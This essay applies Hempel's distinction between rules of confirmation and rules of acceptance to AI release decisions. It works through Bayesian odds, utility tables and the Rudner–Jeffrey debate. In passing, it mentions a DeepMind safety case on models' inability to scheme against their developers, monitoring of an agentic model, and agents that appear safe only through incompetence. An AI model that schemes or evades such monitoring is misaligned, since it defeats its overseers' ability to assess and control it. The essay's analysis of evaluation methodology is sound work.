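# Rules of confirmation and rules of acceptance in acting on AI safety evaluations

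## What is decided when an AI model passes a safety evaluation?

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, something dangerous. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and some governments run their own. The results are evidence about the model, but better testing alone does not settle how much evidence is enough to release it. The philosopher Carl Hempel's *Science and Human Values* (1960) distinguishes rules of confirmation, which determine how strongly evidence supports a claim, from rules of acceptance, which determine how strong that support must be before scientists accept the claim. The same distinction applies when a company uses test results to decide whether to release a model.

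Suppose a developer has trained a new chat model and wants to sell access to it. The safety team collects 520 requests that a model should refuse, such as requests for ransomware code or a way to poison a neighbour. The team puts each request to the model once and grades each answer. None of the answers is harmful. Somebody writes "passed" on the report, and the developer must now decide whether to release the model.

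The case is invented but typical, and its number comes from AdvBench, a widely cited public set of 520 adversarial prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the same routine at every major laboratory, where staff assemble a set of prompts, score the model's responses for harmfulness, and publish the outcome as evidence that the model is safe enough to deploy.

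*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey with more than 100 expert contributors, uses "evaluation" for any systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment. Deployment means putting the model into real use. A company can deploy a model to its own staff, to a few customers it has vetted, or to everyone.

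A system card is a document in which a developer publishes its test results for a model and its reasoning about release. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes one with each new model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. The card is based on a company safety framework, a policy that the developer writes in advance. The framework usually takes an if-then form: if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the company will apply stated protections. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025.

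### Evidence, acceptance and action

The word "passed" conflates the finding that a model gave no harmful answer to 520 requests, the claim that the model is safe enough, which somebody may now accept, and the act of releasing it. The finding doesn't always entitle a company to accept the claim, and a company that does accept it can still hold back the release.

The finding applies only to the requests tested, the way they were put, and the standard used to grade them. In Anthropic's child safety tests, for example, testers sent Claude Opus 5 single harmful requests with no standing instructions from the company, and 100% of its responses were harmless. In the same setting, Anthropic also ran longer conversations in which a simulated user works towards a harmful goal over many turns. Opus 5 behaved appropriately throughout in 86% of these conversations. The two tests are graded differently,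 so the percentages don't measure the same thing. Still, someone who had seen only the first result could truthfully have written "passed" without knowing about the second.

An AI model can also pass a safety evaluation because it is too incompetent to do the harmful thing being tested. For example, an agent may fail to send a fraudulent message only because it cannot find the "send" button. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) introduces a test for AI agents that operate a phone, partly to stop evaluators from crediting agents as safe when they do nothing useful at the risky moment. The paper presents the test as a diagnostic tool and states that it does not certify an agent as safe to deploy, since safety in use also depends on the product's safeguards and on monitoring. Bengio and colleagues make a more general point about red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and look for faults.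 Finding no risk does not show that the risk is low, because testers often miss faults, particularly when they have little time or access.

The claim is a hypothesis, which in Hempel's broad usage is any statement or set of statements in empirical science, whether about a particular event or a general law. "This model is safe enough" does not quite qualify until somebody says what "enough" means, for example that the model will give harmful answers to fewer than one in a thousand harmful requests once it is in use. That statement is either true or false, and the 520 graded answers are evidence for or against it.

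Engineers have a standard way to lay this out, called a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into a claim, which is a true-or-false statement about some object; evidence, which establishes facts; and an argument that leads from the evidence to the claim. The developer with the 520 clean answers has a claim and some evidence, but uses the word "passed" in place of an argument connecting them.

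To accept a hypothesis is to treat it as true for the time being and stop testing it. People constantly do this without proof, and Hempel (1981) observed that we act on such beliefs and even stake our lives on some of them. A developer makes a false acceptance if it accepts that a model is safe enough when it is not, and a false rejection if it rejects that claim when it is true and holds back a model that would have done no serious harm. A cautious developer may prefer to say that it has not yet accepted the claim, rather than that it has rejected it, but customers have to wait for the model either way. Inductive risk is the danger of making either error when the evidence is incomplete, as evidence about a model's future behaviour always is.

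Harm may reveal a false acceptance, but a false rejection often goes unnoticed because nobody observes how well the model would have behaved if the developer had released it. A developer that learns only from the mistakes it can see will therefore learn more about false acceptances than about false rejections.

The developer must also decide how to act. In September 2026 Anthropic released a single trained model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for the general public, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1, for individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted, has looser safeguards in those areas. Anthropic tested one model and took two different actions with it, so what the tests showed about the model cannot alone have determined what to do.

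OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, in the same month, is more striking because the company accepted an alarming hypothesis and released the model anyway. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company suspected that Astra might be extremely capable at hacking. After gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, it concluded that the model met the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without human direction. That conclusion called for stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two days later the model was on sale, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described its protections, which included monitoring for misbehaviour whenever outside customers' use of the model involves tools. Whether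 the protections are good enough is open to argument, but a reader who treated the test result as the decision would have expected OpenAI to withhold Astra.

Outsiders cannot always tell how the steps from safety evaluation to release connect. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case for the claim that its models were unable to scheme (pursue hidden aims against their developers' wishes), and cited it in the model card, a shorter relative of the system card, for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company's framework allows public release only after an acceptable assessment of a model's dangerous capabilities. But *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that its reviewers could not tell from the published documents whether the safety case had played a part in the decision to deploy or was a piece of research. The problem is not limited to one company. According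 to Bengio and colleagues, highly consequential release decisions rest partly on evaluations, but there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

### How a test result changes the odds

Evidence comes in strengths, and Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives a way to put a number on them. The rule is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 that a model is unsafe mean one chance that it is unsafe for every four that it is safe, which is a probability of one in five. In this form, which Kaur applies to safety tests, the rule is a single multiplication:

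posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that the model is unsafe before anyone takes the test result into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence, is the probability of the result if the model is unsafe divided by its probability if the model is safe.

Suppose a developer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that a model is unsafe and runs a short test. An unsafe model would give a clean result 40% of the time, and a safe one 80% of the time, because a model can be safe enough and still slip occasionally. If the result is clean, the likelihood ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.80, or 0.5. Multiplying the starting odds by 0.5 gives 1 to 8, so the probability that the model is unsafe drops from 20% to about 11%.

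Counting models gives the same answer and shows why the rule works. Suppose there are fifty models like this one, ten unsafe and forty safe, so the odds that a model is unsafe are 1 to 4. Four of the unsafe models and thirty-two of the safe ones get a clean result, so the odds that a model with a clean result is unsafe are 4 to 32, or 1 to 8.

A result with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so it is not evidence, however much work went into getting it. A ratio below 1 favours safety, and a ratio above 1 favours danger. Calculating the ratio requires both probabilities, but people talking informally about passing notice that a safe model would probably pass and forget to ask how often an unsafe model would pass too. In the case of the clumsy phone agent, if unsafe agents often get clean results because they fumble the task, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and a clean result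 is very weak evidence.

These figures are only illustrative. How much evidence of safety 520 clean answers provide depends heavily on how rare the harm is. The prior odds might come from experience with earlier models or from what the developer knows about the training, and two competent people may choose different odds.

### Why two kinds of rule

Bayes' rule can serve as a rule of confirmation, which is a rule for telling which evidence supports or undermines a hypothesis and, if possible, how strongly. It gives the developer odds of 1 to 8. The developer needs a rule of acceptance to decide whether those odds are good enough. Such a rule sets how strong the support must be before anyone accepts or rejects the hypothesis. The degree of support at which the decision changes is called the acceptance threshold.

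Suppose two members of the developer's release committee have both worked out that the odds of the model being unsafe are 1 to 8. They also agree on what each mistake would lead to. If they release an unsafe model, fraudsters will use it to rob some strangers before the company can withdraw it. If they hold back a safe one, customers will go without a useful tool for three months. She thinks the fraud would be five times as bad as the delay, and he thinks it would be twenty times as bad. Holding the model back is eight times as likely to be a mistake as releasing it, so releasing makes sense to anyone who thinks the fraud would be less than eight times as bad as the delay. She therefore votes to release and he votes to wait. Neither has misread the test, and each vote is correct given how that person weighs the two harms.

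More testing might change his mind, since more good results could push the odds below 1 to 20, but no test could show him that twenty was the wrong number.

A third member shares the first one's view of the stakes but distrusts the way the company trained this model. She started at even odds that the model was unsafe, and the same test result has lowered them only to 1 to 2. She also votes to wait, because at those odds the risk of an unsafe release, which she considers five times as bad as a delay, is too high. Her vote matches the second member's, but hers depends on her doubts about the model, so information about the training could change it. If the committee records only "two against release", its record won't show which disagreements are about the model and which are about the stakes.

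The same confusion can affect the reported odds. A member who dreads the fraud has good reason to ask for better odds before release. But if his fear leads him to report odds of 1 to 2 when he believes they are 1 to 8, his colleagues can no longer tell what the test found. If they then apply a strict threshold of their own, they will count the fear of fraud twice, once in the odds and once in the threshold.

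## How did Hempel separate rules of confirmation from rules of acceptance?

A committee member who reports worse odds than he believes, because he dreads the fraud, is treating a value judgment as evidence. In *Science and Human Values*, Hempel argued that a value judgment can never be evidence for a hypothesis about the world, but that we need value judgments to tell a good rule of acceptance from a bad one. He reconciled these views by specifying where values enter scientific work.

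According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel*, Hempel (1905–1997) studied in Berlin, left Germany as Hitler gained power, and taught for two decades at Princeton, where his approach dominated the philosophy of science. He believed that symbolic logic was key to solving many philosophical problems, and much of his work tries to state the methods of science as explicit rules.

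Hempel (1945), in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)*, already used the phrase "rules of acceptance" and split the testing of a hypothesis into three phases. First, scientists make observations and accept reports of them. Then they compare the hypothesis with these reports to see whether the reports confirm it, disconfirm it or have no bearing on it. Finally, they accept the hypothesis, reject it, or wait for more evidence. Hempel regarded the comparison as pure logic because it relates sentences to other sentences, whereas accepting or rejecting a hypothesis is a decision that somebody makes.

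The rule of confirmation Hempel proposed in that paper is, roughly, that a report confirms a general hypothesis if the hypothesis holds for every object the report mentions. Two black ravens confirm "all ravens are black". By the same rule, either three or 520 harmless answers confirm the hypothesis that a model will answer every harmful request harmlessly. The rule determines whether evidence supports a hypothesis but not how strongly, so it doesn't help in deciding when to stop testing. Hempel wanted rules of acceptance for that decision, and in 1945 he called it an open question how far logic alone could supply them. By 1960 he had decided that such rules also need values, a the conclusion he reached through a question about ethics.

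### Which value judgments can science test?

Hempel's 1960 essay starts with nuclear fission and population growth, examples of the new powers and problems that science had given people. He asks whether scientific methods can also establish what people ought to do about them. His answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of value judgment.

Suppose careful research had shown that a restrictive upbringing makes children resentful, guilty and timid, while a permissive one makes them happy and resourceful. Hempel argued that this would prove only that *if* parents want happy and resourceful children, they do better to be permissive. He called this an instrumental judgment of value. Such a judgment rates an action as good for reaching some goal, which means that the action will definitely or probably bring the goal about, or that people will definitely or probably miss the goal without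 it. Stated this way, the judgment no longer uses the word "good" and is a claim about means and ends that researchers can test like any other.

A categorical judgment of value is unconditional. Medical research can establish that a large dose of morphine will end the suffering of an incurably ill patient, and it may also show how to prolong the patient's life and suffering. Neither finding determines whether ending the suffering matters more than preserving the life. Hempel's clearest example is the sentence "Killing is evil". No observation follows from it, so none could count for or against it. The sentence "Many religions condemn killing as evil" is different because anyone can check whether it is true.

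Hempel went further and held that a sentence like "Killing is evil" is neither true nor false, because it expresses a standard of conduct and describes nothing. Many philosophers disagree and think such sentences state facts. But his case for two kinds of rule needs only the weaker claim that test results alone do not rank outcomes from better to worse. Someone who thinks it is a fact that killing is evil can still agree that experiments did not establish it.

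Hempel also considered attempts to derive the ranking from science indirectly. Some writers had based ethics on the theory of evolution, but one group derived a duty to struggle and another a duty to cooperate. The two duties could not both follow from the theory unless it contradicted itself. Anyone who based ethics on the scientific study of human needs would have to assume that satisfying needs is good and decide which needs come first when they conflict. Both of these are categorical value judgments.

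Hempel used a thought experiment from the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace to show that the gap has nothing to do with the immaturity of science. Laplace's demon knows the exact state of the universe at one moment and all the laws of nature, and can calculate from them everything that will happen. Hempel imagined someone consulting the demon about a moral decision. The demon can set out every consequence of each course of action, however remote, but that person still has to judge which of these futures is best. Hempel admitted that he had "cheated a little", since in a universe as predictable as Laplace's the demon would know in advance what the person was going to choose.

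An all-knowing demon might tell an AI developer that releasing a certain model would let fraudsters rob forty strangers and would give ten thousand customers a tool they badly wanted. The developer would still have to decide whether the benefit justifies the harm. That decision requires values but no rule of acceptance, because a developer with complete knowledge runs no risk of accepting something false. Real developers have incomplete evidence, so they must also decide how much weight to give the risk of being wrong.

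Hempel described their position using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice. Applying the theory requires facts about the available actions and their possible outcomes, with probabilities where anyone can supply them. It also requires numbers, called utilities, for how good or bad each outcome would be. One common rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The maximin rule is to choose the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad, and the maximax rule is to choose the action with the best possible outcome. These rules often lead to different choices in the same situation, and Hempel took them to express different degrees of caution and optimism. A decision therefore depends on values both in assigning utilities and in choosing a rule.

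### Where values enter scientific method

After asking whether science can establish values, Hempel asked whether science presupposes them. In one sense it obviously does, because people take up research and choose their topics according to what they care about. These values explain why a scientist studies something, but they have no bearing on whether the findings are correct.

Value judgments would raise a far more serious problem if they were among the grounds for accepting a hypothesis. Hempel imagined a scientist who argues that a belt of radiation surrounds the Earth. The scientist offers instrument readings from rockets, the established theories needed to interpret them, and the statement that it is good to find out the truth. Colleagues would strike out the last item, even if they agreed with it, because it makes the existence of the belt neither more nor less likely. Similarly, fear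 of fraud is a good reason to test whether a model will help fraudsters, but it isn't evidence that the model will.

Values enter when scientists have to decide whether the evidence is enough to accept a law. Galileo's law of falling bodies covers future falls, which nobody has observed, so scientists who accept it take an inductive risk, as they do with any law. Hempel said that a precise account of scientific knowledge would need both rules of confirmation and rules of acceptance.

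A scientist who applies a rule of acceptance may accept a true hypothesis, reject a false one, accept a false one or reject a true one. Science aims at the first two outcomes. The other two are errors, called false acceptance and false rejection, and on a given body of evidence a rule can usually avoid one only by risking more of the other. A rule could eliminate false rejections by accepting every hypothesis, or false acceptances by accepting none.

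Suppose that, over a hundred hypotheses, one rule would produce two false acceptances and twenty false rejections, and another would produce twenty false acceptances and two false rejections. Both make twenty-two mistakes. We can't determine which rule is better by logic, or by gathering more data on their error rates, which we already know. We need to know how bad each kind of mistake is. This is why Hempel wrote that the problem of finding adequate rules of acceptance "has no clear meaning" until somebody assigns values to the four outcomes.

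Hempel concluded that value judgments help to justify the rules by which scientists accept hypotheses, but are not part of what the hypotheses assert and are never evidence for them. In *Turns in the Evolution of the Problem of Induction*, Hempel (1981) made the same point about Kepler's laws of planetary motion. The laws neither contain nor imply a value judgment, although astronomers had to judge the evidence good enough before accepting them.

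A sceptic might ask what justifies the values themselves. Hempel replied that every justification has to stop somewhere, just as a proof in geometry starts from unproved postulates, but that the stopping points can change. His example is a city administration that must choose between policies for material comfort and policies for cultural life. It has to rank the two to act at all, but it can reverse the ranking later, even though it cannot undo what it has already done. New facts can lead people to reverse a ranking, for instance when they discover that a goal they prized comes only with dreadful side effects.

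Scientists likewise treat an instrument reading as settled until they find reason to doubt it. Hempel called such provisional stopping points, in both morals and science, "relative ultimates".

### A batch of tablets

Assigning values is easiest when accepting a hypothesis means taking a specific action. In his 1962 paper *Deductive-Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation*, Hempel took his examples from industrial quality control. In one, a factory makes ball bearings whose diameters must fall within a certain tolerance. Inspectors measure a random sample to test the hypothesis that the whole output meets the standard. Accepting the hypothesis means shipping the bearings, and rejecting it means sending them back for reprocessing. The factory can put at least a rough price on each of the four outcomes.

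Hempel imagined a firm that tests a sample of vaccine vials for purity. A mistake about purity may be more serious if doctors will give the vaccine to people than if vets will give it to animals. On the same test results, a sensible decision rule might therefore tell the firm to reject the hypothesis that the vials are pure enough in the first case and accept it in the second. Hempel concluded that in such cases the firm is choosing between courses of action, and that it is not really correct to speak of accepting or rejecting the hypothesis as such.

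In 1981 Hempel worked a case of this sort through with numbers. He adapted it from the philosopher Richard Rudner, who had argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept hypotheses. A drug company has made a large batch of tablets. Too much of the active ingredient is poisonous and too little does nothing. Chemists analyse a random sample, and on their evidence the probability that every tablet in the batch is safe and effective is 0.75. Hempel supposed the following utilities:

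| | All the tablets are safe and effective | Some are not |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the hypothesis (release the batch) | +200 | −1000 |
| Reject the hypothesis (hold the batch back) | −60 | +300 |

The expected utility of each choice is then:

accept: 0.75 × 200 − 0.25 × 1000 = 150 − 250 = −100

reject: 0.75 × (−60) + 0.25 × 300 = −45 + 75 = +30

The company should hold the batch back. (The printed article gives −150 for accepting, an arithmetic error that doesn't change this conclusion.)

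The company should reject the batch even though it is three times as likely to be good as bad. "Reject" is misleading here, because nobody at the company need believe that the tablets are faulty. Conversely, rescuers are right to dig through a collapsed building even when the chance of finding anyone alive is one in fifty, given what a life is worth. Hempel noted in 1962 that a decision rule can require us to "accept" a very improbable hypothesis if we would gain enough by acting on it and being right. The rule then shows that it is rational to act as if the hypothesis were true, but not that it is rational to believe it.

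How probable would the hypothesis have to be before the company should release the tablets? Hempel did not work this out, but his numbers determine it. Write *p* for the probability that the whole batch is good. The two choices are equally attractive when their expected utilities are equal:

200*p* − 1000(1 − *p*) = −60*p* + 300(1 − *p*)

Collecting terms gives 1560*p* = 1300, so the company's acceptance threshold is *p* = 5/6, or about 0.83. If further tests raised the probability to 0.90, the expected utility would be 80 for releasing the batch and −24 for holding it back, so the company should release it.

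The threshold depends on only two differences in the table. If some of the tablets are bad, holding the batch is worth 1300 more than releasing it (+300 against −1000). If all are good, releasing it is worth 260 more than holding it (+200 against −60). The first difference is five times the second, so the company needs odds of at least five to one that the batch is good to justify releasing it, and the chemists' evidence gives odds of only three to one. Adding 50 to both entries in either column would not change the threshold, because the company cannot choose which column it is in.

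Now suppose that the tablets are for animals, and that releasing a bad batch would cost 200 instead of 1000, with everything else as before. The difference in the right-hand column falls to 500, and the threshold falls to 500/760, or about 0.66. The company should now release the batch, even though the chemists' report is the same.

Hempel also applied the maximin rule, which needs no probabilities. The worst result of releasing the tablets is −1000 and the worst result of holding them back is −60, so under maximin the company should also hold them back. The two rules give the same answer partly by luck. At a probability of 0.999, releasing the batch has an expected utility of almost 199, while holding it back has one close to −60. Under maximin the company should still hold the tablets back, because −1000 remains possible, and testing anything less than the whole batch would not change that.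 A developer that applied maximin to AI models with utilities like these could stop running evaluations, since no result that left any doubt could affect its decision. That is a strong objection to using maximin where evidence is available, although the rule has more appeal where nobody can estimate the probabilities.

Hempel made up the utilities and did not say whose they were. The company's accountants and its patients would probably assign different ones. The calculation shows what follows once somebody has chosen the utilities.

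### Why not accept whatever is probable enough?

Hempel rejected the use of a single probability threshold for accepting hypotheses because of the lottery paradox. Under this proposal, which he described as plausible and common, scientists would accept any hypothesis whose probability on the evidence is above, say, 0.99, whatever their purpose. This might seem to let them avoid assigning values to outcomes.

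In a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so the rule requires accepting that each one will lose. Someone who follows the rule will accept a thousand statements that together imply that no ticket will win, while knowing that one will.

The trouble comes from combining the rule with two requirements that Hempel set in 1962 for any rational body of beliefs. A person who accepts some statements must also accept whatever follows logically from them, and the statements a person accepts must not contradict each other. Both requirements are hard to give up, because there is little point in accepting the premises of a valid argument while refusing its conclusion, and contradictory beliefs are no guide to what to expect.

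Requiring a higher probability does not help either. Hempel described a case with the same structure in which someone tosses a fair coin ten times. Each of the 1,024 possible sequences of heads and tails has a probability of just over 0.999 of *not* coming up, yet one of them has to come up. If we raise the threshold to 0.99999, the same problem arises with seventeen tosses, and it arises for any threshold below certainty if there are enough tosses.

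Something similar can happen with safety claims, though without an outright contradiction. Suppose a developer accepts a hundred independent claims about a model, each with a probability of 0.99. The probability that all hundred are true is only about 0.37. Anyone who infers from these claims that the model is safe in all hundred respects has accepted something that is probably false.

The paradox causes much less trouble for decisions about what to do. If a lottery has a thousand tickets at a dollar each and a prize of 500 dollars, a sensible person can decline each ticket and still refuse to bet that nobody will win. She judges each choice by its own probability and stakes, and doesn't have to combine her refusals into a belief about the whole lottery. But scientists do seem to combine the hypotheses they have accepted and to reason from one to the next, so Hempel needed a better rule for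 accepting hypotheses.

### Acceptance in pure science

In 1960 Hempel found it much harder to say what the four outcomes are worth in pure science, where a physicist who accepts a value for the speed of light may have no shipment to send out and no patient to protect. He described the goal of pure science, in terms he admitted were rather vague, as an increasingly reliable, extensive and theoretically organised body of information about the world. He pointed out that if people instead wanted a comforting or beautiful view of the world, it would be unreasonable for them to insist that their beliefs fit the evidence closely. So people justify even the strictest respect for evidence by what they are trying to achieve.

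In the 1962 paper Hempel tried to quantify the goal. He introduced the term "epistemic utility" for the value that accepting or rejecting a hypothesis has for pure research, leaving aside money, prestige, safety and every other practical gain. Because scientists seek truths, and prefer informative ones to trivial ones, he tentatively suggested that the utility of accepting a true hypothesis is the amount of new information it adds to what they already accept. The utility of accepting a false hypothesis is the negative of that amount, and the utility of leaving the question open is zero, whether the hypothesis is true or false.

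The rule for maximising expected utility can now do for the physicist what it did for the drug company. Write *m* for the amount of new information in the hypothesis and *p* for its probability. The expected epistemic utility of accepting it is

*pm* − (1 − *p*)*m* = *m*(2*p* − 1)

which is above zero whenever *p* is more than one half. To reject the hypothesis is to accept its denial, and by the same reasoning that is worth doing whenever *p* is less than one half. Hempel had derived a rule of acceptance from a plausible account of what science is for, and the rule was to accept anything more likely than not.

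Hempel saw at once that this was "far too liberal". No scientist would accept a theory just because it was 51% probable. The formula also has the odd result that a sweeping theory of matter and a small claim about one pebble need the same probability to be accepted, because the amount of information changes the size of the expected gain or loss but not its sign. Suspending judgment is also never the single best option under the formula, although good scientists do it often. The three options tie at a probability of exactly one half, and at any other probability either accepting or rejecting is better.

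In 1981 Hempel added that the measure also leads back to the lottery paradox. It must, since each ticket is far more likely than not to lose. Earlier in the same article, he wrote that taking account of the value of avoiding mistakes can overcome the paradox, but his own attempt to do that for pure science had not overcome it.

An obvious fix is to make the loss from accepting a false hypothesis larger than the gain from accepting a true one. If the loss were nine times the gain, scientists would accept a hypothesis only when its probability exceeded 0.9, and they would suspend judgment over a wide range of middle probabilities. That is closer to how they behave. But the choice of nine would need a justification, and a lottery with enough tickets would create the same problem for the new threshold as for the old one.

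Hempel thought his measure was too narrow, because scientists also care whether a hypothesis simplifies the whole system of accepted statements and whether it explains and predicts a good deal. In 1962 he hoped that a richer measure might account for these aims. Nearly twenty years later he was less hopeful, largely because the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists agree on the virtues of a good theory but have no precise way to measure them and do not agree on their relative weights.

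A theory's breadth of scope, for example, is hard to measure. Newton's theory seems to cover many kinds of phenomena, such as falling stones, pendulums and planets. To count the kinds, we need to know why the fall of a metal ball and the fall of a wooden one count as a single kind. The reason can't be that the same law covers both, because Newton's basic laws also cover the planets and the pendulums. All of these would then be one kind, and the theory would have no breadth. Hempel concluded that the prospects of an objective definition of epistemic utility "seem very dim indeed".

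Hempel was less pessimistic about rules of acceptance for narrow problems, such as measuring a quantity or testing a statistical hypothesis. He thought that scientists already had fairly precise rules for these and followed them. The claim that a model gives harmful answers to fewer than one in a thousand harmful requests is a statistical hypothesis, so its testers need not worry about the difficulty of choosing between Newton and Einstein. And because a company uses the result to decide whether to release the model or hold it back, the testers can at least begin to assign values to the outcomes, as the drug company did.

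Hempel also had difficulty with rules of confirmation. The tablet example begins with a probability of 0.75, which he assumed an adequate theory of evidential support would supply. In 1981 he still regarded it as an open problem whether anyone could produce such a theory for hypotheses in general.

Hempel was also unsure whether pure science needs rules of acceptance. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had argued in 1956 that scientists should report how probable hypotheses are and leave it to others to act on them. In the 1962 paper, Hempel compared this view with the more familiar one, in which scientific knowledge is a stock of accepted statements, and wrote that he knew of no satisfactory general way to decide between them. By 1981 he leaned towards acceptance. He suggested that adding a hypothesis to the stock is itself a kind of action, which scientists take to increase knowledge.

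## Should scientists accept hypotheses, or only report how probable they are?

Hempel's doubts about whether pure science needs rules of acceptance grew out of an exchange between the philosophers Rudner and Jeffrey. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists cannot do their work without making moral judgments. Jeffrey (1956) replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that they can, provided they only report how probable hypotheses are and stop accepting them. A team that tests AI models has the same choice. It can declare a model safe enough, or report how likely that is and leave the decision to somebody else.

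### Rudner's argument

Other writers had already claimed that science involves values. They pointed out that people must want a science before they can have one, that scientists study the problems they care about, and that they bring their prejudices into the laboratory. Rudner found these arguments "utterly too frail". A defender of value-free science can answer that people choose to do science, and choose their problems, before the scientific work begins, and that prejudice is a fault which good scientists try to correct. Rudner wanted to show that even a faultless scientist would have to make value judgments. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

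1. Scientists, in their work as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
4. Therefore scientists, in their work as scientists, make value judgments.

He illustrated the third premise with two factory products. We would demand a great deal of evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. We would need much less evidence to accept that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is free of defects.

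Rudner thought that statistics made the point precise. Before running a standard statistical test, a researcher chooses a significance level, the chance she will tolerate of rejecting the tested hypothesis when it is true. Rudner quoted a textbook that says researchers commonly use 5%, 1% or 0.3%, and that there is "nothing sacred" about these values. The data don't determine which level she should use. If she picks 5% because everybody else does, she has still decided how much risk to run, but without thinking about it.

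He also wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had required, before setting off the first atomic bomb, that the explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. He wondered why they considered that probability high enough, and whether any of them had framed the question this way.

Rudner thought that scientists who ignore these value judgments still make them, but haphazardly. To be objective, he thought, scientists should state exactly which value judgments they have made.

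### Jeffrey's reply

Hempel had raised a similar objection in a 1949 book review, according to Henschen's *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, and Jeffrey wrote his paper at Hempel's suggestion. Jeffrey agreed that *if* scientists accept hypotheses, they must make value judgments. He took this as a reason to deny that accepting hypotheses is their job.

In his main example, a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. This makes it probable, to some degree, that the whole batch is free of the virus. Whether it is probable enough for the laboratory to accept the hypothesis depends on what the vaccine is for, which is not part of the hypothesis. A physician may want to give it to a child, or a vet may want to give it to a pet monkey.

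Suppose the odds are 50 to 1 that the lot is clean. The physician thinks injecting a child with live virus would be 200 times as bad as making the child wait for another lot, so she needs odds of at least 200 to 1. The vet thinks injecting the monkey with live virus would be ten times as bad as making it wait, so he needs only 10 to 1. If the laboratory announces that it accepts the hypothesis that the lot is clean, and the physician relies on this, she will inoculate the child when by her own standards she should wait. If it announces a rejection, and the vet relies on that, the monkey will go without a vaccine he should have used. If it reports odds of 50 to 1, both can make the right choice.

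The laboratory can't solve this problem by adopting the strictest standard that any user might have, because that standard is too strict for everybody with less at stake. The problem is worse for general laws. People use the same law in countless decisions, so Jeffrey thought it meaningless to ask how serious it is, in general, to accept one by mistake. He thought scientists could either give everyone the same probability or decide separately for each use whether to accept the hypothesis.

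AI evaluations fit this pattern well. When Anthropic released one model to the public with strict safeguards and to vetted customers with looser ones, it could not have based both decisions on a single verdict of "safe enough".

Jeffrey also denied that people must treat a hypothesis as certain before they can act on it. Suppose a skater thinks the odds are 4 to 1 that the ice on a lake will hold her. If she would enjoy an afternoon's skating as much as she would hate a soaking, she should go out on the ice. She must either skate or not, but while skating she can still think there is one chance in five of a soaking.

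### Four difficulties with reporting only probabilities

Jeffrey conceded that his view faced difficulties which "may be fatal". Hempel later listed three that Jeffrey had discussed and added one of his own.

Rudner anticipated Jeffrey's reply. He wrote that a scientist who determines that a hypothesis has a probability of 0.9 has accepted another hypothesis, that the probability is 0.9, and that accepting it also requires value judgments. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. The philosopher Heather Douglas has objected that this leads to an endless regress, in which each probability needs a further probability to support it. Henschen replies that the series is short in real research. In an experiment on rats, for example, researchers assign a probability to the hypothesis, another to the statistical assumptions behind it, and perhaps an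 informal one to the accuracy of the measurements, and then they stop.

That shows where researchers stop, but a critic will ask what entitles them to stop there. A better answer to Rudner is that someone can have a degree of belief without believing anything about that degree. The skater who would bet at 4 to 1 needn't have any opinion about her own odds. Doubts about a probability can also be included in the probability itself. Someone who thinks 0.9 and 0.7 are equally likely to be right should bet as if the probability were 0.8.

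Neither point covers publication, though. A laboratory that prints "0.9" has decided that its calculations are checked well enough for other people to rely on them, and it ought to check harder if lives depend on the figure. Rudner is therefore right that reporting a probability involves a value judgment, but it is a smaller one. The laboratory can decide how carefully to check the number without deciding how high it must be before anyone uses the vaccine.

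Jeffrey's view also requires a satisfactory way to assign probabilities to hypotheses, and there is no generally accepted theory of how to do this. Jeffrey noted that the leading school of statisticians in his day thought that for many sets of hypotheses, no assignment of probabilities could be justified. Abraham Wald, a member of that school, proposed a method that doesn't require these probabilities. It applies maximin to the rules for drawing conclusions from data, so the researcher picks the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest. Jeffrey thought this was far too pessimistic as a general policy because it treats nature as an opponent who knows what we fear. The method also doesn't give a single verdict for all purposes. It can recommend one hypothesis for deciding whether to inoculate a child and another for deciding whether to inoculate a monkey, because the losses differ.

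An AI evaluator can avoid part of this difficulty by reporting the likelihood ratio and letting readers supply their own prior odds. She must still estimate how often unsafe models would pass her test, which may be just as hard.

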